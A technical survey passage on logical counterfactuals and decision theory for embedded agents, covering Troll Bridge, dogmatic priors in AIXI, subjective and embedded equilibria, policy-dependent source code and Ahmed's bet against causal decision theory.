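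The inferential theory avoids Demski's Dutch book because the agent's two valuations are always equal under it. It also gives the logical answer in the repeated Newcomb problem. But it gets Troll Bridge wrong. If an agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion and then adds "I cross" to its knowledge, it has to conclude that the bridge will explode. Almost any version of the theory allows this inference, so the Löbian argument holds. Demski therefore thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong too.

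### Agreement in real situations only

His compromise, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, keeps counterfactuals separate from conditional expectations but adds rules that make the two agree in real situations. Suppose an agent at the troll's bridge assigns counterfactual values of 10 to crossing and 0 to staying, and its conditional expectations happen to be the same, so no bookmaker can exploit it. If it had proved that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual value could stay at 10 and it would still cross safely. That would contradict the proof, so no such proof can exist, and the two values differ only in a situation that never arises.

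A commenter objected that giving the agent an unshakable belief that crossing is worth 10 isn't enough, because a theory has to explain why the counterfactuals agree with the conditional expectations and how they adjust when they don't. Demski answers that the two should gradually converge as the agent learns. If they kept disagreeing, the agent would have a reason to test the action, provided it didn't fear a disaster. The rules for counterfactuals must still be loose enough that a proof doesn't immediately determine one.

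One way to get this behaviour is to change how conditional bets work. Traders normally build a bet on "safe, if the agent crosses" from two separate bets, one that the agent crosses safely and one that it doesn't cross. The second bet provides the refund if the agent doesn't cross. Once PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the bet on a safe crossing becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of safety drops to zero before the agent has crossed.

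Demski suggests binding the two parts into a single contract that traders can't split. A trader who had seen the proof and bet on an explosion would then make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. If the agent crosses and the bridge holds, that trader loses, so the price of a bet on safety can stay high despite the proof. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the same contract would refund bets on the action not taken, which is what the logical trader needs.

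One drawback is that the proposal abandons the ratio formula for conditional probability even for actions whose probability is above zero, where philosophers who reject the formula as a definition generally still accept it. The agent would also probably need the chicken rule again, because bets that are always void can't give an action a usable value. Demski thinks this needn't bring back the Troll Bridge problem, since the contracts could still lead the agent to cross by making crossing look good. But he admits the idea sounds like "a huge hack".

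A commenter raised a more serious problem. Suppose that the agent's counterfactuals come from some reasoning system X instead of PA, and that the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is enough like ordinary logic, the agent can repeat the Löbian argument inside X. Demski replied that the argument fails if X is very weak, as the subjective theory intends it to be. He conceded that an agent that learned to trust something like PA when forming its counterfactuals would be vulnerable again, and that the wrong initial distribution of wealth among the traders could produce such an agent. The commenter also doubted that a good learning method would avoid the problem, because nobody can point to the wrong inference in the Troll Bridge proof, so it is unclear why an agent should learn to reject it.

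In 2021, Demski had no concrete construction of the restrictive theory. He thought someone had once worked out something like these conditional bets for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. That version probably also responded to proofs, which the new bets are meant not to do. He also hadn't proved that the counterfactuals would converge or listed the rules that would make them converge. Readers later asked in the comments whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics.

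One of them described a theory in which one forms a counterfactual by specifying a variable's value, instead of by supposing that a sentence is true. According to its inventor, an agent using the theory crosses the troll's bridge, cooperates with copies of itself, and keeps its counterfactuals in line with conditional expectations wherever those make sense. The agent's behaviour in Newcomb's problem depends on how one formalizes the problem. The inventor had not fully formalized the theory and had no account of how an agent would learn its counterfactuals. No finished version of Demski's compromise seems to have appeared.

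### Choosing counterfactuals by their results

A theory could perhaps allow many counterfactuals but add a rule for choosing among them. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* shows why such a rule is needed. Suppose you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If we hold the coin's result fixed, you would have been right had you guessed tails. But if we instead hold fixed that your guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads and you would have been wrong. The post calls a concept of counterfactuals "thin" if it allows both answers and "thick" if it selects one. For a coin, we can use our knowledge of causes to choose between them. According to the post, nobody had yet formalized a thick concept for uncertainty about logical facts.

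*Counterfactuals and reflective oracles* proposes choosing counterfactuals by the utility they yield. (A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.) In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that values the \$10 at 0 gets \$5, and an agent that values it at 10 gets \$10, so the rule selects the accurate value. In Troll Bridge, it selects the belief that crossing is worth 10. In the repeated Newcomb problem, it selects the logical hypothesis, which earns \$10 a round instead of \$1. Permissive CDT allows the worse belief in all three cases.

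Such a rule ensures good choices but not accurate counterfactuals. The agent that takes the train gets 10 whether it values the bus at 6 or at −100, so both beliefs satisfy the rule equally well. The rule also requires someone to know what the agent would get if it had different counterfactuals, which is itself a counterfactual question. A designer who can see both banknotes can answer it, but the agent with the spurious proof would answer it wrongly, because it would expect to take the \$10 and get nothing.

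## What experience can and cannot correct

An agent that acts for long enough can learn from experience which counterfactuals give good results, but only by seeing what follows from the actions it takes. Its beliefs about what would follow from actions it never takes are called off-path beliefs, and no observation ever tests them. This need not matter if the remaining errors in these beliefs make no difference to what agents do, and a theorem establishes this for one large class of games.

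### Wrong only about what never happens

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the theorem in 1993, using a concept they called the subjective Nash equilibrium. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) state two conditions for it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent's policy (its rule for what to do after every possible history) must be a best response to its own beliefs about the others and the environment. Those beliefs, combined with the policy, must also give every course of events its actual probability. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each policy must be a best response to what the others would actually do, even after moves that nobody makes.

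Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Ann is sure that Bob will defect whatever she does, so she always defects. Bob defects because he expects her to, but if she ever cooperated, he would cooperate in the next round and continue for as long as she did. Ann never discovers that she is wrong about Bob, because she never cooperates and he defects in every round, as she predicted.

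Kalai and Lehrer considered repeated games with perfect monitoring, where players see all earlier moves and know their own payoffs. In such games, every subjective Nash equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. We can see why by replacing the real Bob with one who defects no matter what. The play stays the same, because only Bob's plans for events that never happen have changed. Ann's belief is now true, and both players are still responding as well as they can. With more players, everyone can see who departed from the usual play first, so we can give the others whatever reactions that player expected.

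Learning leads to a subjective Nash equilibrium if each agent's initial beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, a positive probability for what the others will actually do. The agent's predictions of actual play then become accurate, and after some finite time the group is very probably as close to equilibrium as one likes. The condition is hard to meet because adding Ann's policy to the list of policies Bob considers possible may change his best response, and adding his new policy to Ann's list may then change hers. Meulemans and colleagues credit earlier researchers with using reflective oracles to resolve this circularity.

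This theorem is the strongest formal support for the permissive view. Agents with false off-path beliefs behave as agents with true ones might have behaved, so someone who only wants to predict their play can ignore the errors. But the errors can still leave the agents worse off. Ann gets 10 by defecting for ten rounds. Against the real Bob, she could have got 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. The theorem guarantees only that her play is a best response to the imaginary Bob in the proof, not to the real one.

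### Agents that dare not deviate

The theorem also depends on Ann knowing what every pair of moves is worth to her, though she may be wrong about what Bob would do. In most environments, an agent has to learn its rewards too, and it may see only part of what happens. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1995 that the match with Nash equilibria fails under these conditions.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a single learner can go wrong. It studies AIXI, the ideal learner described at the start, which gives a positive probability to every environment that a program can simulate. These probabilities depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a program can compute, some choice of machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward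 from doing so. They call the resulting initial beliefs a dogmatic prior because fear of "going to hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

In one example, an agent has two actions and two hypotheses. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it cares about their long-run average.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Going left pays | Going right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/11 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
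| Hell | 10/11 | 0.2 | 0, and 0 in every later round whatever the agent does |

Going left forever is worth 0.2. Going right is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{11} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{10}{11} \times 0 \approx 0.08,$$

so the agent goes left and receives 0.2. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities where they were:

$$P(\text{hell} \mid 0.2) = \frac{\frac{10}{11} \times 1}{\frac{10}{11} \times 1 + \frac{1}{11} \times 1} = \frac{10}{11}.$$

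After a million rounds, the agent is exactly as frightened as it was in the first. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, the agent has given up 0.7 in every round without ever seeing anything to make it suspicious.

The probabilities come from Leike and Hutter's construction. For a threshold ε, hell gets probability 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary environment gets ε/(1+ε). The table uses ε = 0.1. Since no reward exceeds 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so the agent would go right only if going left gave very little reward.

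This agent's belief is a definite claim about the world, and it could be true. If it were, going left would be the only way to avoid ruin, and we would admire the agent's restraint. So this agent has not misused a conditional, unlike the agent that takes the \$5 because of a proof.

The effect on performance can be severe. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI will stick to it and get a third of the available reward, when random guessing would get half. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because the threat of later punishment can't deter it. The agent can also recover in certain environments where no mistake is permanent. If its planning horizon grows without limit there, it eventually acts as well as possible.

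Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They consider allowing only languages into which programs from some ordinary reference language can be translated with few extra bits. With ε = 0.1, a dogmatic language easily meets this condition, since the translation adds at most 4 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to classes of environments that don't include the agent's overall mixture of beliefs. It pairs each environment with a twin that is identical until the agent deviates, and moves most of the probability to the twins.

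Meulemans and colleagues conclude that, in any environment, any deterministic policies, however foolish, form a subjective Nash equilibrium under some set of beliefs. So once agents have to learn their own rewards, requiring each agent to respond best to beliefs that its experience never contradicts does not constrain deterministic behaviour. Anyone who makes this the only test of off-path beliefs has to accept the behaviour of the agent that goes left forever as reasonable.

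### Experiments that are worth their cost

Forced exploration would eventually make the agent go right, but it has the dangers already described. Demski's alternative is for the agent to experiment only when the information is worth what it gives up to get it. This needs no special rule, because an agent that plans ahead does it anyway.

The dogmatic agent plans ahead too. The figure of 0.08 already includes everything it would gain by discovering that the ordinary hypothesis is true, namely 0.9 in every later round. To see what stops it, suppose that going right under the bad hypothesis pays 0 in that round but has no lasting effect. With three rounds to play, going left throughout yields 0.6. Going right once and then doing whatever has proved better yields

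$$\tfrac{1}{11} \times 2.7 + \tfrac{10}{11} \times 0.4 \approx 0.61.$$

So three rounds are enough to justify the experiment, although the agent is as pessimistic as before about what it will find. The belief that the damage would be permanent protects the dogma from being tested.

For this reason, a proof that an agent will learn by worthwhile experiments alone has to assume something about traps, which are situations the agent can enter but can't recover from. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a weak and a strong version. The weak version assumes that there are no traps and that the agent is almost certain of this. The strong version assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, and the aim is to prove that an agent that cares enough about the future explores whatever it thinks is safe. Fear of traps would then be the only obstacle to such learning. Demski had proved neither version.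 A commenter thought something like the weak assumption was clearly enough, for instance if time is divided into separate episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next.

The weak assumption is convenient for proving a theorem but is a poor guide to building an agent. An agent that is confident there are no traps learns quickly if it is right, but otherwise it walks into them. The strong version is safer, but it does not correct the dogmatic agent.

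Meulemans and colleagues mention a bolder method called Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. The agent in the table would pick the ordinary hypothesis with probability 1/11 each time. After 50 picks, the chance that it had still never gone right would be $(10/11)^{50}$, which is less than 1%. Going right is excellent if the ordinary hypothesis is true, but if the other one is, the agent is almost certainly ruined by then. Leike and Hutter find a similar problem with BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that adds exploration to AIXI. Its value, averaged over time, approaches the best value still available, but it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging. Because the criterion counts only the value still available, an agent can also satisfy it by falling into a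 trap in which every choice is equally bad.

Experiments cannot correct some errors, even when nothing is dangerous. Demski's assumptions for Permissive CDT include one that excludes problems like Newcomb's. In these problems, as in the repeated version of Newcomb's, rival hypotheses can make the same predictions about every reward the agent receives. He hopes to show that the agent would at least eliminate the hypotheses that experiments can rule out. It would have to choose among the rest by how plausible it finds them.

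Information about untaken actions can also come from someone else. Demski notes that one of Eisenstat's theorems requires feedback on such actions, which is implausible for an agent on its own but less so for an agent with a human supervisor. People couldn't comment on every alternative in every decision, but they could concentrate on the counterfactuals that look very wrong. If a supervisor knew that going right was safe, the dogmatic agent could learn this from them without anyone having to go right, provided it believed them. But for an action that nobody has tried, the supervisor's knowledge will come from the same kind of general reasoning that the agent could attempt itself.

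### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far don't use their own choices as evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues replace hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, and chooses by a form of EDT. It can think, "If I cooperate, that is evidence that agents like me cooperate."

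Meulemans and colleagues keep every conditional expectation defined by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent's beliefs give every action positive probability after every history. Beliefs that include one universe in which everything happens at random satisfy this assumption. Given this and a grain of truth, they prove that agents in an infinitely repeated game with perfect monitoring get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In the approximate form, each agent responds best to its beliefs and assigns every event a probability within ε of the true one.

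This guarantee puts almost no constraint on the value the agent assigns to an action it doesn't take. Suppose an agent always goes left, gives going right a probability of 0.001, and is certain that disaster would follow if it went right. It assigns 0.001 to "I go right and disaster follows", and the true probability is 0, so its error is only 0.001. But its probability of disaster given that it goes right is still 1. Making ε a thousand times smaller only forces the agent to be surer that it won't go right.

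In the limit, the probability of going right may reach zero, and the conditional expectation is 0/0 again. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with what they call a conditional completion. One takes a sequence of models that give every action a positive probability and come ever closer to the agent's actual beliefs, and uses the limit of their conditional probabilities. But different sequences can approach the same beliefs. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each is certain that both will cooperate. Here are two sequences that lead to this certainty as δ shrinks to zero:

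| With probability 1 − δ | With probability δ | If I defected, the other would | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | both defect | defect | 2 | 1 |
| both cooperate | only I defect | cooperate | 2 | 3 |

Meulemans and colleagues use the first sequence to show that cooperation can be an equilibrium for such agents. Each agent would rather defect under the second, which corresponds to Selten's independent trembles. A record of unbroken cooperation fits both sequences equally well, so the agent's initial beliefs or the theorist must determine which counterfactual to use.

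Another of their examples shows how much depends on those initial beliefs. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with probability α that it is, and otherwise takes the other's policy to be an independent draw from a known range. With the payoffs above, an agent prefers to cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the range defects in the first $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds in which both defected, the probability that the other is a copy is

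$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose $m_k$ falls towards 0.25 as the rounds go by, because a quarter of the range would defect forever. If α is 0.3, the probability rises towards 0.63, and once it passes one half, both agents cooperate from then on. If α is 0.1, the probability never gets above 0.31, and they defect forever. The second pair gets 1 a round when it could have got 2, because each agent doubts that if it cooperated, the other would too. The doubt is unfounded, since they are copies, but it is consistent with their experience.

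Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. This argument concerns which beliefs to start with, and the agents' experience doesn't settle it. Experience also doesn't settle why a counterfactual holds. Another agent in their paper doesn't model itself at all but believes that its environment copies its moves, and it too can end up cooperating with its twin. It falsely believes that its choice causes the other's, but as long as both cooperate, its predictions are as good as those of an agent that understands the situation.

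Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, to say which counterfactuals are right. In this equilibrium, all agents evaluate the actions they don't take using the same externally given distribution over possible universes. That distribution might reflect a natural connection such as kinship, or a designer's decision to run the same program in every agent. Some subjective embedded equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces. So for these agents, Kalai and Lehrer's result fails even in repeated games where everyone sees every move and knows the payoffs. Agents that start with the same beliefs do approach the behaviour of an embedded equilibrium, but any distribution describing how their policies are related must then come from those shared beliefs.

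### Learning that the world copies you

These guarantees all assume that the agent treats a universe containing itself as possible. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. Its agent, joint AIXI, treats its actions and percepts (what it observes and the rewards it receives) as a single sequence. It predicts this sequence with Solomonoff's universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all the probability models that programs can approximate from below. Joint AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any model in the mixture, so Wyeth and Hutter analyse the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

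In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. Using an earlier theorem about universal prediction, Wyeth and Hutter show that some sequences of actions keep the predictor from ever becoming reliably certain of the pattern. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor, which takes actions as given and predicts only percepts, doesn't have this problem.

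A small correction called normalisation fixes this. Solomonoff's distribution leaves some probability for the sequence to stop, so the probabilities of the possible next digits can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each of them by their sum. For example, if the predictor gives 0.60 to the copied digit, 0.02 to the other one and 0.38 to stopping, the normalised probability of the copied digit is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, after normalisation, the probability of the percept that comes next approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The original error therefore came from giving too much probability to stopping, since in the long run the predictor gave the correct digit far more probability than the other one.

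They think the repair is unlikely to work for environments that involve chance, though the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the adversary's sequences when choosing its own actions. Even the repaired theorem covers only the percept that follows the action the agent takes. For example, an agent that always outputs 0 in the copying environment comes to predict its reward of 0 almost perfectly. Only outputting 1 earns a positive reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent ever learns this.

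### Checking the better offers

Perhaps a standard can require an agent to examine its rejected options without requiring an accurate belief about each of them. Oesterheld and colleagues propose one for agents that face a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The standard has two parts:

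- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

This applies to an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day, takes the \$5 and expects \$5. Suppose one hypothesis recommends taking the \$10 and predicts a reward of \$10. The agent has to test this hypothesis, even if it has a spurious proof that the \$10 is worthless. Every test yields the predicted \$10, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some day on, its estimate must therefore be at least \$10. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must also receive \$10 on average, which means taking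 the \$10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

The agent needs no opinion about the \$5. Likewise, someone who takes a train worth 10 has no reason to learn whether the bus is worth 6 or −100. They would need to try the bus only if it were promised to be worth more than 10, and if it fell short often enough, they could ignore the promise nearly all the time. So the standard tolerates errors about inferior options but not errors that keep the agent from discovering a better one.

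Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet the standard, although it needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do. In their construction, hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis number $i$ on round $n$. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the sum each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

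The guarantee holds only in the limit, so an agent that meets the standard may behave foolishly for any finite time. The guarantee also applies to agents that care only about the reward in the current round. This makes it poorly suited to traps, because the agent must test a hypothesis that promises a high reward even if the action it recommends is fatal. The standard also doesn't always determine how agents act toward one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that meet it can settle into mutual cooperation or many other patterns, as long as each gets more than it could secure by defecting.

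A problem that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer shows why they don't define what rewards untaken options would have given. One option gives a reward of ½ for certain. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the certain ½ can conclude from the rules that the other option was worth 1 in that round. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of what other choices would have given. By that measure, the agent loses ½ in every round, yet it gets 0 whenever it takes the other option. Under the new standard, the agent learns to take the ½ and to expect ½.

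The accurate value for the other option depends on whether we hold the program's choice fixed. The value is 1 if we do, and imagine only that the agent somehow ends up with the other option. It is 0 if the program's choice changes along with the action.

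## What else would have to be different if the agent had acted otherwise

The same choice about what to hold fixed arises for any action that has causes. If the agent had acted otherwise, something that led to the action would also have to be different, and theorists disagree about what. Absurd counterfactuals may result from varying the wrong thing.

### A robot that has read its own code

Jessica Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X, although it felt free to take Y. Later it runs A on the observations it had when it decided, and A outputs X. The robot still wants to say that it could have taken Y. For that to be true, there must be a possible world in which A outputs Y on the same observations. But A's output on those observations is a mathematical fact, so that world contradicts itself.

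One reader replied that there is no contradiction as long as the robot keeps the hypothesis apart from its beliefs about the actual world, as if in a sandbox. Taylor answered that the contradiction arises inside the sandbox, where the robot assumes that A returns Y but can also run A and find that A returns X.

Taylor concludes that nobody has given a good account of inconsistent worlds, and that in a sense nobody could, because reasoning about them eventually reaches a contradiction. The robot's sense that it had a choice still needs explaining, and Taylor offers two explanations that don't use such worlds.

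### No fact about the untaken action

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows if it takes X or if it takes Y. It treats the answers as material conditionals and picks the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it has worked out that it takes X, every conditional that begins "if it takes Y" becomes vacuously true, but the robot no longer needs those conditionals to decide.

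If there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, a counterfactual about the untaken action can't be inaccurate, so the standard of accuracy for every option no longer applies. The counterfactual can still be unreasonable, because it can conflict with the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the traveller who values the bus at −100 hasn't decided yet, has read the timetable, and expects an ordinary journey if it takes the bus. Then −100 is a mistake given its own beliefs, whether or not there is a fact about the journey it never makes. A nonrealist can therefore still require counterfactuals to agree with the agent's conditional expectations and respect proof, at least while the agent is undecided.

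These demands don't rule out spurious counterfactuals, since the agent that takes the \$5 has respected a valid proof. Taylor accepts that nonrealism has this problem and thinks it probably needs the chicken rule, which leads to Troll Bridge.

It is also hard for a nonrealist to say what is wrong with taking the \$5, because the obvious complaint, that the agent would have got more by taking the \$10, is a claim about an action it didn't take. A designer who doesn't yet know what the agent will do can say that a program that takes the \$10 should earn more, so the verdict depends on who gives it and what they know. Taylor considers this relativism the main problem with nonrealism, because it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's action. A reader suggested trusting whoever knows more, but an observer who has run the agent's code knows what it will do, so for that observer every conditional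 about the alternative is vacuous.

Demski thinks conditional probabilities suit a nonrealist better than material conditionals do. He thinks a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its "if" part holds. A material conditional doesn't qualify, because it is always true when its "if" part is false. Neither does a conditional probability, because it is undefined. But being undefined may fit better with the nonrealist's view that there is no fact to know.

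### A different action, a different program

Taylor came to prefer a second explanation, policy-dependent source code. No program can implement two different policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been some other program, B, and it wouldn't have seen that its code was A. On this view, the robot's mistake was to imagine taking a different action while assuming it would still have read the same code. If it changes both, it no longer has to imagine an inconsistent world.

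So what the robot reads now can depend on what it would do later. Taylor accepts that this makes analysis harder, because we can no longer assume observations depend only on earlier actions. A commenter compared the robot to an agent facing a predictor, because learning "my code is A" is much like learning "the predictor expects me to do whatever A does".

Taylor argues that the change also blocks spurious proofs without needing the chicken rule. Such a proof uses what the agent's code returns to show that the agent won't take the \$10. But if the agent would have had different code had it taken the \$10, a proof about its actual code doesn't settle what would have followed.

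The theory has to specify which program B would be, and Taylor agrees that this is often underdetermined. Demski's objection is that the most plausible answer may be a bad guide to action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite a lifetime of evidence in favour of left. Such programs may mostly exist in very different worlds. If right pays 100 in 10% of those worlds and 5 in the rest, then going right seems to be worth

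$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5,$$

so the agent goes right and gets 5.

Experience might not fix this problem. Demski imagines alternative selves with built-in exceptions, such as "go right whenever I have gone right on no more than a tenth of my turns". If one of them lives in a world where going right yields an extremely high reward, the real agent may copy it each time its own record meets the condition. It would then go right about once in ten turns and average 9.5 instead of 10. Demski admits that this is a loose sketch, since Taylor hasn't specified a decision procedure. The agent that thought it would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it had the opposite problem, because it imagined an alternative self that was unrealistically badly off.

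Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. Suppose a program that maximizes some quantity goes right when left is obviously better. There are three possible explanations:

- going right maximizes the quantity after all;
- the program was maximizing something else;
- the program wasn't a maximizer.

Someone who keeps the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. Taylor grants that worlds of the other two kinds may be strange in troublesome ways, and compares the problem to the smoking lesion. Taylor expects the theory to have a lot in common with EDT.

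The reply defends the theory's consistency well, but Demski objected to the choices the theory leads to. The agent needs to know how much it would gain by going right on the road in front of it, and it can get this wrong even if the world it considers is consistent. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail for this reason.

Another commenter suggested changing as little as possible, so that B is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the theory. It gives the right answer in the road example, because the payoffs stay the same, but it doesn't explain why the programmers would have added the exception. Stopping at the code leaves a mismatch between the program and the people who wrote it, but tracing the causes further back may lead to another strange world. Taylor prefers to trace them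 back, and expects the explanation to end in different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, or in the agent being somewhere else in the world.

In Taylor's theory, a counterfactual doesn't have to be about the agent with the code it actually has. The theory still requires a consistent answer about every option, but so far it has no general method for finding one.

### Replacing the agent with one that simply acts

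The forum user JoshuaOSHickman has proposed a similar replacement to resolve spurious counterfactuals. In his example, a professor considers slashing the tyres of his own car. The professor is sensible, so if he did it, he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps that he badly needed an excuse not to travel. But that doesn't make slashing them a good idea now. To evaluate an action, the professor should imagine someone just like himself who is already committed to it, and ignore why that person might have chosen it.

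In the five-and-ten problem, the world becomes a function that takes an agent and returns a payoff. Let $A_5$ be a copy of the agent that we have set to take the \$5, and $A_{10}$ a copy that we have set to take the \$10. The real agent then looks for proofs of

$$U(A_5) = x \ \text{ and } \ U(A_{10}) = y$$

and takes the \$5 only if it finds one with $x > y$. These statements have no "if" part that could be false, so they can't be vacuously true. If PA is sound, the only provable values are 5 and 10, and the agent takes the \$10.

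A commenter said that this is essentially CDT, with the replacement acting like an intervention on the agent's choice. But whether it behaves like CDT depends on how one writes the world. Suppose the world in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Replacing the program in both places makes taking only the opaque box worth \$1,000,000. Replacing it only in the choice leaves the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes looks better.

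The proposal does worse when the outcome depends on why an agent acts. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses for any reason except that crossing looked good. The replacement crosses because someone set it to cross, so the bridge explodes. The real agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays, although it could have crossed safely if it had thought crossing was worthwhile. Taylor makes the same point about inserting special cases into source code, since a troll could regard crossing because of a special case as stupid.

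JoshuaOSHickman noticed a related failure in the prisoner's dilemma, against an opponent that cooperates only if that makes the agent cooperate. Each replacement does the same thing whatever the opponent does, so the opponent defects against both. The replacement that cooperates gets 0 and the one that defects gets 1, so the agent defects and gets 1, when mutual cooperation would have given it 2. The result depends on exactly how the opponent is programmed. JoshuaOSHickman proposes assuming that other agents don't distinguish between a choice and a prior commitment to the same action, which is a strong assumption about agents that can read each other's code.

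The proposal has a more basic problem for embedded agents, because it starts from a world with a marked place where different agents can be inserted. This supplies the function from actions to outcomes that Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent lacks. The proposal removes the spurious proof for a designer who has already written the world this way, but an agent inside a world still has to work out where all the copies of itself are.

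### When the laws settle the choice

If you trace the causes of an action back far enough, you reach physics. If the laws are deterministic, random events can't explain why the agent would have acted differently, and an ordinary person has the same trouble as the robot. Gallow presents this problem as a conflict between four plausible claims. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, nothing ever violates them, and you choose option $a$.

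1. If you hadn't chosen $a$, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
2. If you hadn't chosen $a$, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you hadn't chosen $a$, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything that necessarily follows from them together would also have been true.

The first two claims imply that the actual laws and initial conditions would have held. Since the laws are deterministic, together they necessitate everything that actually happens. The fourth claim then implies that everything that actually happens would still have happened, including your choosing $a$, which contradicts the third claim.

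Standard theories of counterfactuals include the fourth claim, so they must reject one of the others. Rejecting the third would mean that nothing depends on your choice and every option has the same value. David Lewis rejects the first. On his account, the past would have been the same until shortly before your choice, when a small "miracle" (a violation of the actual laws) would have led you to choose differently. Cian Dorr rejects the second and says that the universe would have been slightly different all the way back to its beginning. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara notes that the dilemma applies to anything that might have been different now, and that others have easily turned it into counterexamples to CDT.

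### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* contains one such counterexample. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She accepts the first by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins \$10 | loses \$1 |
| Bet 2 | wins \$1 | loses \$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that the laws are deterministic. So if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins \$1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses \$1, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

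CDT holds the past fixed. If $p$ is Suzie's probability for P, the two bets are worth

$$10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10.$$

CDT values Bet 1 at \$9 more than Bet 2 whatever $p$ is, so it recommends the bet that she is certain to lose. This is so even if she is certain that she will take Bet 2. Then $p = 1$, and CDT values Bet 1 at \$10, which nobody who takes Bet 1 can win unless the laws fail.

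Here an unreasonable counterfactual decides the choice, although it contains no logical mistake. It comes from holding the past fixed, which normally makes a causal counterfactual sensible. Ahmed concludes that making a choice is more like picking between roads that were always separate than like reaching a fork in one road. On this view, Suzie is choosing between a world where P was always true and one where it was always false.

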